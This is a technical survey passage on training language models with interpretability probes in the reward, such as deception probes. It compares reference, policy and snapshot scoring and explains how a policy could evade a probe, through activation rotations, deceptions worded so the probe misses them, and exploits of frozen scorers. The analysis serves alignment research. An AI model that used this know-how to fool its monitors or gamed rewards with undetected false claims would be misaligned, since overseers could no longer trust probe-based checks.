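For some rewards, dropping the direct term does not change the average gradient. The KL penalty log(π/π_ref) also depends on the policy's weights, but its direct term averages to zero. The probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this fact to show that a detached log-probability reward still gives the right gradient on average. For a probe score s, the average of ∇s need not be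 zero.

The closest experimental parallel comes from other ways of estimating the KL divergence. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, comparing the plain log-ratio, known as K1, with a less noisy estimator, K3. Both are correct on average, but the direct term of K3 does not vanish. Training was stable with a detached K1 in the reward and collapsed with a detached K3, so dropping the direct term can matter in practice. Putting K3 in the loss and differentiating it also gives a biased gradient, but training stayed stable. A probe's score behaves differently from a KL estimate, so these results don't predict what will happen with a probe.

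With reference scoring, the frozen model's activations depend only on the text, so the direct term is exactly zero. The text term is the whole gradient of a fixed objective, the expected score under the reference model. Developers can't differentiate through this probe to update the policy, because the policy's weights affect the score only through the choice of discrete tokens.

With policy scoring, the objective changes as training proceeds. At update k, the detached gradient is that of

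E[s(y, θ_k)], with y drawn from π_θ,

where θ_k stays fixed at the current weights. The next update uses the new weights and so follows a new objective. Snapshot scoring holds the objective fixed between refreshes.

This also complicates the training log. Let g be the text term and d the direct term. A small step of size η along g changes the expected score by about

η(g·g + g·d).

The first product can't be negative, but the second can have either sign. If it is positive, the logged score rises faster than the change in text explains. If it is negative and large enough, the logged score falls even though the update favoured high-scoring responses. To separate the two effects, researchers have to score the same text under the old and the new weights.

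Developers can instead put the score in the loss and differentiate through the probe. If the probe marks an unwanted property, they minimise

L = −E[A log π_θ(y)] + μ E[s(y, θ)],

where A is the advantage from the task reward, μ sets the weight of the probe, and the software treats the sampled responses as fixed. The update then includes the direct term and omits the score's text term. Shah and colleagues note that, for KL estimators, adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient, up to a scale factor, when the rollouts come from the current policy. The same holds for a probe.

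| Set-up | Text term | Direct term | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference scoring, in the reward | included | zero | favours texts that score well on a fixed scale |
| Policy scoring, in the reward | included | dropped | favours texts that score well under the current weights |
| Policy scoring, in the loss | dropped | included | changes the score of texts already sampled |
| Policy scoring, in both | included | included | follows the full gradient |

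### The rotation argument

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists using a probe in the loss and using one in the reward as separate methods. He adds that nobody yet knows how much harder it is to break a probe when no gradients pass through it. Much of the debate has taken place in blog posts and comment threads. Both sides accept that a detached reward sends no gradient through the probe, but they disagree about what this implies.

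Defenders of detached rewards say that the reward selects among texts and does not push a given text towards different activations. Their best argument is that a model's activations can change completely while its outputs stay the same. If every component that writes to the residual stream multiplies its output by a rotation matrix Q, and every component that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation, each activation h becomes Qh. Every layer still computes what it did before, so the policy gives each text the same probability as before.

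Rotating an activation can change a fixed probe's score without removing the information the probe was measuring. Suppose the probe has weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0, and the activation is h = (3, 1). The logit w·h is 3 and the score is 0.95. A quarter-turn moves h to (−1, 3), so the logit becomes −1 and the score falls to 0.27. The information is still there, since a new probe with weights (0, 1) gives a logit of 3 again.

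Many current models restrict the choice of invertible matrix because they use RMSNorm, which divides each activation by its root-mean-square size. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that a rotation is compatible with this step because it preserves lengths, unlike stretching. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models with the older LayerNorm need rewriting first, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and so treats one direction differently from the rest. All layers must share one rotation because they write to the same residual stream. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of symmetry to explain why some optimisers train language models faster.

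Let v be the direction in weight space that begins a rotation like the one described above. Moving along v changes no response's probability, so v·∇log π_θ(y) = 0 for every y. The text term, the only one a detached reward contributes, is a weighted sum of these gradients, so it has no component along v, whatever scores the probe assigns. The direct term usually does, so a differentiable probe loss can rotate the activations away from the probe without changing any output, and a KL penalty does not counteract this.

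This result covers only changes that leave every output the same, while real updates change outputs and activations together. It also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its step can have a component along v even when the gradient has none. Adam could then rotate the activations slightly, but the direct gradient would still have no influence on the direction.

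### Whether reinforcement can find the same loopholes

Critics reply that the policy and its activations are parts of one network. The activations produce each token, which then shapes later activations. Reinforcement makes high-scoring responses more likely, however the network produced them. If some deceptive responses earn a high task reward and the probe misses them, training will favour them. On this view, moving the probe from the loss to the reward affects only how fast the policy can find a loophole.

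The critics are right that the reward selects among texts, but their argument is weaker if they mean that it also selects directly among different activations for the same text. Under a given set of weights, a prompt and response produce one set of activations, apart from small numerical differences, so a batch of rollouts never includes the same lie in both a detectable and an undetectable form. PPO and GRPO only compare texts under the current weights, whereas a method that tried many random changes to the weights and kept those with the highest scores could select for altered activations.

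But an update that makes one text more likely also changes how the network processes other texts. Suppose the policy sometimes introduces a false claim as a harmless simplification, and the probe gives these responses low scores. Rewarding them could strengthen an internal pattern that represents falsehoods as simplifications. That pattern might then also activate on older false texts and lower their scores. In the notation above, g·d would favour evasion even though the software never computed d. The derivation allows this but doesn't show how often it happens.

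We also don't know whether the damage would be limited to one probe. A commenter on Nanda's essay expected reinforcement learning to be worse in this respect than differentiating through the probe. The commenter thought differentiating would mostly teach the model to evade that probe, while a reward would favour behaviour that evades other probes too. Nanda replied that he would rather settle such questions by experiment.

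In the same reply, Nanda pointed out that a conventional reward model with a linear output layer is basically a probe on the last layer's activations, and that developers have trained against such models without obvious harm to interpretability. But developers normally keep the reward model separate from the policy and freeze its weights during reinforcement learning, so the precedent is relevant to reference scoring but provides little evidence about policy scoring.

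### How rare evasions spread

The remaining disagreement is over whether the encouraging experiments used enough reinforcement learning to reveal the problem. Critics say they did not. They also think slow learning could make the problem worse, because weaker pressure against deception gives the policy more time to find a form of it that evades detection.

Suppose that one rollout in 10,000 is deceptive and the probe misses it. With 1,024 rollouts per update, such a response appears about once every ten updates. GRPO can then reinforce it strongly. If the other 63 rollouts in a group of 64 all receive the same lower reward, the deceptive one gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the others about −0.13. But one large update may not make the behaviour common, because the policy also has to repeat it on other prompts, and another kind of response may receive the same reward.

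For example, let a finished task earn 1 and subtract twice the deception score, with detected deception scoring 0.9 and everything else 0.1. The totals are

- honest success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- undetected false claim of success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- honest failure: 0 − 0.2 = −0.2
- detected false claim of success: 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

Undetected deception earns no more reward than honest success, so the policy gains most from deceiving on tasks it can't do honestly. Nanda makes a similar argument about training in general: the probe has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but if a desirable alternative exists, the probe only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to learn.

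A short run without evasion is weak evidence about a long one, especially on tasks where honest success is rare. But the critics haven't shown that longer runs always reach the same result as training through the probe. The direct term can reach some solutions, such as the pure rotation, toward which the text term provides no gradient. One of the critics also accepts that the two kinds of optimisation can produce very different results.

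### Byrnes's argument and its correction

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, asks whether a different architecture could avoid the problem. Byrnes agrees that rewarding a language model on the output of an interpretability tool is almost certainly a bad idea in its straightforward form, but he argues that the human brain does something similar. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to activity inside its learned model of the world.

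Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified account, prediction errors train the beliefs, and rewards train the desires, which assign a value to each thought or plan. The interpretability system reads the beliefs and affects the reward, but the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs. He concludes that "the loop doesn't close", because the system creates no gradient that directly undermines its own accuracy.

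Byrnes corrected this on 13 February 2026. Suppose the beliefs already contain plan A, a deception that triggers the probe, and plan B, one that doesn't. Learning from prediction errors doesn't favour B, or create it if it is missing. But if the system happens to follow B, the reward makes B more likely next time. A partly evasive plan may also get some extra reward, so the system can move towards B in steps. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than the one for language models, because the reward can't directly rewrite the structure of the beliefs.

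The correction concedes the critics' main point, that selection alone can favour evasion even when no gradient reaches the representation. Language models also lack Byrnes's separation, because the same weights help produce both the activations and the token choices. A commenter on his post suggested applying rewards from interpretability tools only to the parameters responsible for desires, but admitted that such parameters may not exist.

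The derivation suggests a cruder version, in which developers freeze the embeddings and every layer up to the one the probe reads. The activations at that layer then depend only on the text, so the direct term is zero even though the score comes from the current policy, and no update can change the probe's score for a fixed text. Training can still change the later layers so that the policy produces texts the probe misjudges.

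A detached reward guarantees that no gradient passes directly through the probe. Under policy scoring, the activations can still shift, because the updates that change the policy's text also change them. Even if the activations for a given text stayed fixed, the policy could learn to write texts that the probe scores wrongly. A probe's accuracy before training gives little assurance that its score will stay valid. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, found that a small Qwen model's arithmetic performance collapsed when they added a nearly perfect correctness probe to its reward.

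## Scoring on a frozen reference model or on the current policy

The policy writes the response, but a probe can score activations from any model that processes the text. This model, called the reader below, can be a frozen copy of the policy, the current policy, or a copy that developers refresh at intervals. The choice of reader determines whether the policy can change its score without changing its text, and whether the score can reflect anything that isn't evident from the text.

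### Three arrangements

Let h_φ(x, y) be the activations that a model with weights φ computes when it processes prompt x and response y, and let g be the probe together with its pooling rule. The internal score is

s_φ(x, y) = g(h_φ(x, y)).

At update k, the policy has weights θ_k and samples y. The three arrangements differ only in φ:

- **Reference scoring:** φ = θ₀, the weights from before reinforcement learning.
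- **Policy scoring:** φ = θ_k, the current weights.
- **Snapshot scoring:** φ = θ_m, where m is the update at which developers last refreshed the copy.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) writes the reader's weights separately from the policy's in the same way, and allows the reader to be an unrelated model.

Suppose a prompt at update 250 asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The developers use a deception probe at layer 14 and refresh their snapshot every 100 updates. In all three arrangements, the policy with weights θ₂₅₀ samples this answer.

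Under reference scoring, the software then passes the prompt and the finished answer through the original model, θ₀, which processes these tokens in one forward pass without generating any (teacher forcing). The probe receives θ₀'s layer-14 activations. Under policy scoring, it receives those of θ₂₅₀ instead, and under snapshot scoring, those of θ₂₀₀. The software then combines the score with the task reward and updates only the policy.

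*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) used reference scoring to discourage reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from padding their reasoning after reaching an answer. The policy wrote a rollout, a frozen copy of the base model processed the same text, and an attention-based probe on two of the copy's layers estimated how much of the reasoning was padding. If the average estimate reached a threshold, the rollout received zero reward and had zero advantage in the update.

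### What a frozen reader provides

Under reference scoring, the score is a fixed function of the prompt and the text. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* when they trained models to write mathematics and coding tasks of suitable difficulty. Their probe read a frozen model's activations and predicted whether a second model, the solver, would solve a task in one to three of eight attempts. The policy could raise its reward only by writing a different task, not by shifting the activations that the probe read for the same task. Developers can also compare scores from different stages of training, because a rollout gets the same score whenever they rescore it.

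The probe also scores activations from the same weights it was fitted on, so changes such as the rotation described earlier can't make its direction outdated.

Finally, the reader and the policy can be unrelated models. Wolf and colleagues kept their probe on Qwen3.5-4B and used it, without further tuning, to train policies from two other model families. For Mistral-7B, the share of coding tasks in the target range rose from 5.2% to 9.6%, and the share of mathematics tasks from 7.4% to 26.4%. The gain on coding tasks was smaller for Phi-3.5-mini. They measured these shares by running the solver, so the results do not depend on the probe's scores. Unrelated models often split text into different tokens. This does not affect a score for the whole response, but developers who want to give PPO a score per token have to map the reader's tokens onto the policy's.

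### Identical text written for different reasons

A frozen reference model receives only the prompt and the text, so it gives the same score to any two policies that answer a prompt in the same words. For example, policies A and B might both write that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A represents Canberra as the capital but has learned to give some wrong answers deliberately, while B represents Sydney as the capital and has made an honest mistake.

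Both answers get the same score, which depends on which city the original model represents as the capital. If it represents Canberra, its activations may resemble those for other deceptive statements, and the probe might give both answers 0.8. Training would then penalise B's mistake as a lie. If it represents Sydney, both answers might get 0.1, and A's deception would go unpenalised. The second error becomes more likely if the policy learns facts during training that the original model lacks.

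Policy scoring could give 0.9 to A's answer and 0.1 to B's, provided the probe is accurate on both sets of activations. It still can't distinguish deceptive from honest copies of the same answer within one GRPO group, because all the rollouts come from the same weights. It can only change how that answer compares with others. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus half the deception score. For A, "Canberra" scores 0.1 on the probe and gets a reward of 0.95, while "Sydney" scores 0.9 and gets −0.45. For B, "Canberra" contradicts what the policy represents as true, so it scores 0.9 and gets 0.55, while "Sydney" scores 0.1 and gets −0.05. Before normalisation, the gap in favour of the correct answer is 1.40 for A and 0.60 for B. Reference scoring would give both policies the same gap.

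The limit does not apply if the reader's input differs between the two cases. If A wrote out a plan to mislead before answering, or a system prompt told it to answer wrongly, a frozen model that processed either one could produce different activations. Developers who remove the reasoning or the system prompt before scoring therefore discard evidence the reader could have used.

How much this matters depends on the property. The difficulty of a mathematics task and the truth of a claim are properties of the text, so little is lost by scoring them on a frozen model. Whether a model believes its own claim depends on the model that wrote it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's decision depended on it. In an experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, two models with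 different hidden goals gave indistinguishable denials, so the probe had to read each model's own activations. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists goals that internals might make easier to specify, including that a model act for the right reasons and not only because it knows it is being watched. Scoring on a reference model suits these goals poorly unless the reasons show in the text.

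Researchers can estimate the loss by comparing the frozen reader with the trained policy. In *EDIT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to grade exam answers and penalised reasoning that strayed from the correct mark. At each step of the reasoning, they read a frozen model's probabilities for the possible final marks instead of using a probe. On 200 test rollouts, the trained policy's probabilities stayed close to the frozen model's, with an average KL divergence of 0.026, compared with 0.064 after GRPO without the penalty. Parekh and Goyal fitted a new probe to the updated policy and also found agreement. On competitive programming problems, the rate of padded responses was 0.267 for ordinary GRPO and 0.076 for their method when measured with the frozen reader, and 0.290 and 0.069 when measured with the new probe. In both experiments the frozen model was a good stand-in on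 average. But neither policy had been trained to conceal anything, and the two models may still differ sharply on a few rollouts.

### What policy scoring provides and what it costs

Scoring on the current policy applies the probe to the activations of the model that wrote the text. It also needs no second model, because the activations can come from a forward pass that the policy runs anyway.

Scoring on the current policy means that the reward for the same text can change as the weights change. Suppose a probe for helpfulness scores response A 0.7 and response B 0.4 at update 100, but 0.5 and 0.6 at update 200. Training first favours A and then B, although neither text has changed. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) notes that the derivation of PPO assumes the reward stays fixed as the policy changes, which is not true of a reward that depends on the policy.

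*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) directly compared scoring on a frozen model with scoring on the current policy. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a small two-layer network computed part of the reward from activations near the end of the model. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the network's output was 0.002 with the frozen model and 0.087 with the current policy. The final policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, was 90.8% with the frozen model and 87.1% with the current policy. These figures come from a single-author preprint and need replication. The comparison also can't show whether the lower win rate came from the changing reward or from a mismatch between the policy's new activations and a network fitted to the old ones.

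*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an idea of the size of this mismatch for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researchers kept an SAE fixed while reinforcement learning changed the model. By the last checkpoint, the overlap between the model's active features and those of the original model had fallen from 1.0 to 0.716. The share of variance that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so a stable reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features still respond to the same things. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, which suggests that a probe or SAE at an earlier layer may stay valid for longer. However, probes in early layers are often less accurate to begin with.

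### Snapshots

Snapshot scoring becomes policy scoring if developers refresh the copy at every update, and reference scoring if they never refresh it. The score for a given text can change only at a refresh, so shifts in the policy's activations do not affect the reward until then, when they all take effect at once. If those shifts lower the deception score of false answers from 0.8 to 0.6, the same answers receive a smaller penalty after the refresh.

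A snapshot also gives only delayed access to the policy's state. If policy A starts giving deliberately wrong answers at update 210, a copy from update 200 can reflect the change only through the text. Developers still need memory for a second set of weights, and the probe still receives activations it was not fitted to.

Refitting the probe at each refresh can address this last problem, but it requires newly labelled rollouts. *RLFR* (2025) does something similar with a more complex scorer of internal activations, which it updates during training on samples selected from the policy's output. Nanda is wary of repeated refitting because each new probe finds the property again and training then works against that probe. He thinks this creates far more pressure against the property being probeable at all. A commenter objected that if the representation has shifted before but stayed linearly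 readable, there is no clear reason to expect the next shift to be worse. Nanda describes his view as an intuition that needs testing.

When Fel and colleagues trained against harmful responses, using a fixed direction on a frozen copy of the initial policy led to less harmfulness, at equal usefulness, than using the continuously updated probes they tried. It also left harmfulness easier to detect in the trained policy. But the two methods also found the direction differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of updating.

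### Compute, memory and prompt format

Reference scoring usually adds a forward pass over every finished rollout. This is much faster than generating the text, because the model processes all the tokens in parallel, and it requires no gradients. However, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a frozen reference model can require a lot of compute at scale because it has to process every rollout in full. Parekh and Goyal needed about 319 milliseconds to score one programming rollout, compared with about 533 milliseconds for the policy's forward and backward pass. For Wu and colleagues, scoring added about 2 seconds to a 12-second training step, which included sampling.

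Developers can often reduce the compute needed for scoring. If the probe reads layer 14 of a 28-layer model, the pass can stop there and use about half the compute. If they already run the reference model to compute a KL penalty, they can save the activations from that pass, provided the probe reads the rollout without any added text. Wu and colleagues had to append a request for the final mark after each reasoning step. They still needed only one scoring pass per rollout, because they added all the requests at once and used an attention mask so that each request could attend only to the steps before it.

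A frozen copy of an 8-billion-parameter model also takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Chu points out that the copy takes no extra memory when the KL penalty already requires a reference model, but many developers now train without the penalty.

Low-rank adapters avoid most of this overhead. They leave each original weight matrix W frozen and train two small matrices B and A, so that the policy uses W + BA. Switching the adapter off restores W. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) computes its reference probabilities with the adapter off, and the same pass could supply reference activations. Snapshots also take little storage, because developers only have to keep old copies of B and A.

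Switching off an adapter restores the model it was attached to, which may not be the one the probe was fitted to. If developers fine-tune a model with an adapter, fit a probe to the result, and then continue training the same adapter with reinforcement learning, switching it off gives them the model from before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues merged their fine-tuned adapter into the weights and trained a new one on top, so removing the new adapter would restore the model the probe was fitted to.

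The prompt format also has to match the one used to fit the probe. A probe fitted to the last token of a response may have been trained on activations at the end-of-turn marker. If the length limit cuts a rollout off, the last token is ordinary text instead, and the score may mean something else. A missing system prompt or a different chat template can cause the same problem. A reader from another model family needs its own template, the same one used when the probe was fitted.

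Under policy scoring, developers must also decide when to record the activations. Recording them during sampling captures the state that produced the text and avoids a second forward pass. Nanda expects this to be awkward because the text-generation software has to support probes. He thinks a second pass afterwards would be easier but would add significant overhead. A commenter replied that the software changes would take a few days at most. The model also never processes the last token it samples, so recording during sampling requires one more step for a last-token probe.

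Developers who recompute the activations after generating the text should do so before updating the weights. PPO often makes several passes over one batch of rollouts, and *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* describes the standard practice as computing the advantages once and reusing them in every pass. If the software instead recomputes the score between passes, the reward for the same text changes from pass to pass, and the later scores come from weights other than those that generated it.

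### When the text becomes unfamiliar

Freezing the reference model fixes its weights, but its inputs still change as the policy learns to write differently. Developers fit the probe to the reference model's activations on a collection of texts, usually written by the original model, and the policy's outputs become unlike those texts. For example, if none of the training texts contained a worked example after the answer, the probe still scores a response that has one, even though the training texts provide no evidence about how it should affect the score.

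*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) shows how a policy can exploit a frozen scorer. Its reward was self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model is in its next-token predictions, rather than a probe score. When a fixed base model computed the reward, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an already solved problem to its answer. This raised the reward, but responses became much longer and accuracy on validation problems collapsed. When the current policy computed the reward, training remained stable. The paper suggests updating the scorer periodically in larger runs.

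This result contradicts any general rule that a frozen reader is safer. Chu's experiment favoured the frozen reader, but the two studies used different scores, and a policy's confidence in its own text may behave quite differently from a probe's estimate of quality.

A frozen reward model much larger than a linear probe can also fail. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) used a frozen 7-billion-parameter model to score the steps of mathematical solutions. A policy trained with these scores as the reward almost entirely stopped putting its final answers in the required box, and accuracy fell by 0.365, to 0.043. Adding a reward for correct answers did not prevent the collapse. When the same model was used only to compute a baseline for the correctness reward, accuracy was about the same as without the model. So the harm came from optimising the scores, though the experiment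 does not establish how much of it was due to unfamiliar text.

Other frozen probes have remained more useful after the policy changed. Parekh and Goyal relabelled programming rollouts from the trained policy and found that the original probe still separated padded from unpadded reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the text became much less varied. The most common topic made up 32% of coding tasks before training and 74% afterwards, most of them about sorting. Yet the share of tasks in the target range, as measured by the solver, rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. The probe remained useful throughout this run, but Wolf and colleagues warn that it can degrade if the policy continues to drift.

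If the policy produces text unfamiliar to the probe, developers can label some recent rollouts, run them through the same frozen model, and refit only the probe. Wolf and colleagues tried a version of this in a small experiment. They trained an additional probe, using tasks the original had wrongly rated as useful as negative examples, and used it to constrain the reward. This kept most of the gain and avoided the concentration on one topic.

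## Telling changed text from changed representations

When a probe or sparse autoencoder scores the policy's own activations, the average score can change because the policy writes different text or because it represents the same text differently. Researchers can separate the two effects by running both the old and new models on text from each.

### The four-way comparison

The comparison needs two collections of responses to the same prompts. The model from before reinforcement learning writes one (the old text) and the trained policy writes the other (the new text). The reference model and the trained policy each process both collections, and the same unchanged probe scores all four sets of activations. In this invented example, the numbers are average deception scores:

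| Model that reads the text | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Trained policy | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Under policy scoring, the log starts at 0.60, when the original model reads its own text, and ends at 0.15, when the trained policy reads its own. The total change is −0.45. Changing the text first and the reader second splits it into

- text shift: 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25
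- representation shift: 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20.

Changing the reader first gives

- representation shift: 0.42 − 0.60 = −0.18
- text shift: 0.15 − 0.42 = −0.27.

Both splits are correct. They differ because the new weights lower the score by 0.18 on old text and by 0.20 on new text. Averaging the two orders gives a text shift of −0.26 and a representation shift of −0.19, but the average can hide a large difference between old and new text. If the old text had scored 0.58 under the new weights instead of 0.42, the representation shift would be −0.02 on old text and still −0.20 on new text. Researchers who rescored only a fixed set of old responses would conclude that the activations had barely moved, although they had moved much more on the text the policy now writes. It is safer to report all four scores.

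Researchers can measure the representation shift more precisely than the text shift. They estimate the text shift by comparing different responses. With 400 independent responses in each collection and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the scores, its standard error is about 0.02. They estimate the representation shift by comparing two readings of the same response, so most of the variation between responses cancels. If the change per response has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 0.005.

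### What the shifts leave open

A text shift of −0.25 could mean that the policy deceives less often, or that it words its deceptions in ways the probe misses.

The representation shift is the change in score on identical text. If the property belongs to the text, such as whether a claim is false, the score has changed even though the property has not. If the property concerns what the model believes, the shift could reflect a real change in belief, because the policy may have come to represent a false claim as true. But the score could also drop because the policy's activations moved away from the probe's direction without any change in belief.

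Only independent labels on new rollouts can show whether the policy has become less deceptive or has learned to evade the probe. For example, if graders who don't see the probe's scores find deception in 58% of the old responses and 33% of the new ones, behaviour has improved. If they find it in 56% of the new ones, the policy has mostly learned to get low scores. The four averages in the table could be the same in both cases. The graders should label a random sample of rollouts, not only those the probe flags, because the probe won't flag deceptive responses that evade it.

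Parekh and Goyal checked their padding probe against a GPT-4.1 judge that saw neither the probe's scores nor its training labels. The judge read 100 competitive programming rollouts from a policy trained with ordinary GRPO and 100 from a policy trained with the probe. It found no padding in 49% of the ordinary policy's rollouts and 73% of the probe-trained policy's. The frozen probe's estimates of these shares were 73% and 92%. A second judge compared pairs of rollouts, one from each policy, and chose the one with more padding for its length. This was the ordinary policy's rollout in 71% of pairs on grade-school mathematics but only 57% on programming. All three measures show less padding in the probe-trained policy's rollouts, but they differ considerably on how much less.

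Labels should cover the text's general quality as well as the target property. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models by differentiating through harmfulness probes, without reinforcement learning. When the researchers kept updating the probes, harmful answers became rarer. But a large share of the responses to harmful prompts were disrupted text, particularly from the Mistral model, and at most 1% were explicit refusals.

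To grade a property that depends on belief, such as honesty, graders also need evidence of what the model believes. The same researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the belief it states without pressure.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

With labels on new rollouts, researchers can also check the probe for three problems, which can occur independently. Its ranking may have worsened, which lowers the AUROC. Its calibration may have drifted. A fixed alarm threshold may have stopped working, which shows in precision (the share of flagged rollouts that have the property) and recall (the share of rollouts with the property that the probe flags).

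For example, a probe might assign logits of 2 and 1 to two deceptive rollouts of a prompt, and −1 and −2 to two honest ones. A threshold of 0 then flags only the deceptive rollouts. If training lowers every logit by 1.5, to 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −3.5, the deceptive rollouts still rank above the honest ones, so the AUROC remains 1.0. But the threshold now misses one of the deceptive rollouts, and recall falls from 100% to 50%. Calibration also gets worse, because a response's predicted probability of being deceptive can fall from 0.50 to 0.18 when it is as likely as before to be deceptive.

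GRPO is unaffected if the reward uses the logit. Suppose all four rollouts solve the task and earn 1 minus 0.1 times the logit. Before the offset, the rewards are 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, and the advantages are

−1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26.

The offset adds 0.15 to every reward and to the group mean, so the advantages do not change. A developer could therefore see training continue normally while an alarm based on the same probe stops triggering.

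The offset cancels only if it is equal across rollouts on the scale of the reward. If the reward uses the probability instead of the logit, the same offset changes the advantages from −1.21, −0.73, 0.73 and 1.21 to −1.44, −0.42, 0.83 and 1.03, which preserves their order but not their spacing. If developers multiply the score by a task reward of 0 or 1, the offset applies only to correct rollouts and changes the reward gap between correct and incorrect ones. If they give zero reward above a threshold, as Parekh and Goyal did, an offset can remove the penalty entirely. Because Parekh and Goyal's reader is frozen, this cannot happen for a fixed text, but it can for new text.

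Offsets can also differ between prompts. GRPO removes these offsets because it compares only rollouts for the same prompt, but they can lower an AUROC computed over all prompts together. It is worse for training when a probe has a high overall AUROC because it detects which prompts tend to elicit deception, but cannot tell a deceptive answer from an honest one to the same prompt. To check whether a probe still works as a GRPO reward, researchers should also compute AUROC within each prompt's group of rollouts.

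A probe's precision can fall even when the probe has not changed. Suppose it flags 90% of deceptive rollouts and 3% of honest ones. If 30% of rollouts are deceptive, about 93% of its flags are correct. If training reduces deception to 1% of rollouts, only about 23% are correct, because honest rollouts now far outnumber deceptive ones. Developers who keep a probe as a monitor after training, as Prasad and colleagues did, therefore need to measure precision and recall on the trained policy's text.

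A probe can pass all these tests and still saturate. Wolf and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration were not enough to predict whether training would succeed, so before training they also measured the variance of the exact reward over tasks sampled from the base policy.

The variance can also disappear later. *PAIR* (2026), which rewarded agents with frozen probes, found that larger learning rates saturated the probe reward within the first 100 GRPO steps. It settled on a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which it describes as slow enough that the policy did not learn to fool the probe within 500 steps. Saturation can be a sign that the policy is fooling the probe, but better responses could also push the reward to its maximum, and the reward log looks the same in both cases.

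### Moving a probe to a changed model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested how much a model can change before an old probe stops working. He used four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each, he trained a logistic-regression probe to separate unsafe from safe requests, then applied it unchanged to two models built from that base: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, here meaning fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model.

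The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that were absent from its training data. All models in a family received the same tokens, so any change in score on these prompts came from a representation shift.

The probes ranked the prompts about as well on the distilled and chat models as on the base models. AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. It changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled models and between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. On a second set of prompts, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the changes over all eight models ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With so few training prompts, these results can't rule out a modest loss. For one distilled model, the confidence interval for the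 change extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow.

The activations had nevertheless changed substantially. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35° under distillation and by 17° to 34° under instruction tuning. If the two classes formed equal round clouds and rotation were the only source of loss, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, which was more than cos θ in every family. A likely reason is that a linear probe's score changes only when activations move along its weight vector, and part of the rotation was perpendicular to that vector. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, and the size of the rotation did not predict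 the change in AUROC.

The thresholds were less stable than the AUROC. On the same text, the AUROC hardly changed between the base and distilled models, but false alarms rose. At a logit of 0, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Thresholds also transferred poorly to new text when the model stayed the same. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

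These results are encouraging for reusing a probe's ranking, but they concern prompts, not responses, and come from models that had not been trained against the probe. A policy trained to lower its probe score might shift its representations along the probe's weight vector much more than a distilled model does.

### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

Tsatsos also tried models trained by reinforcement learning alone, in a preliminary run that he documented less fully. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had hardly changed either. The cosine similarity between the base and trained models' activations for the same prompt averaged 0.9998 or higher, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.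 He adds that these results aren't evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

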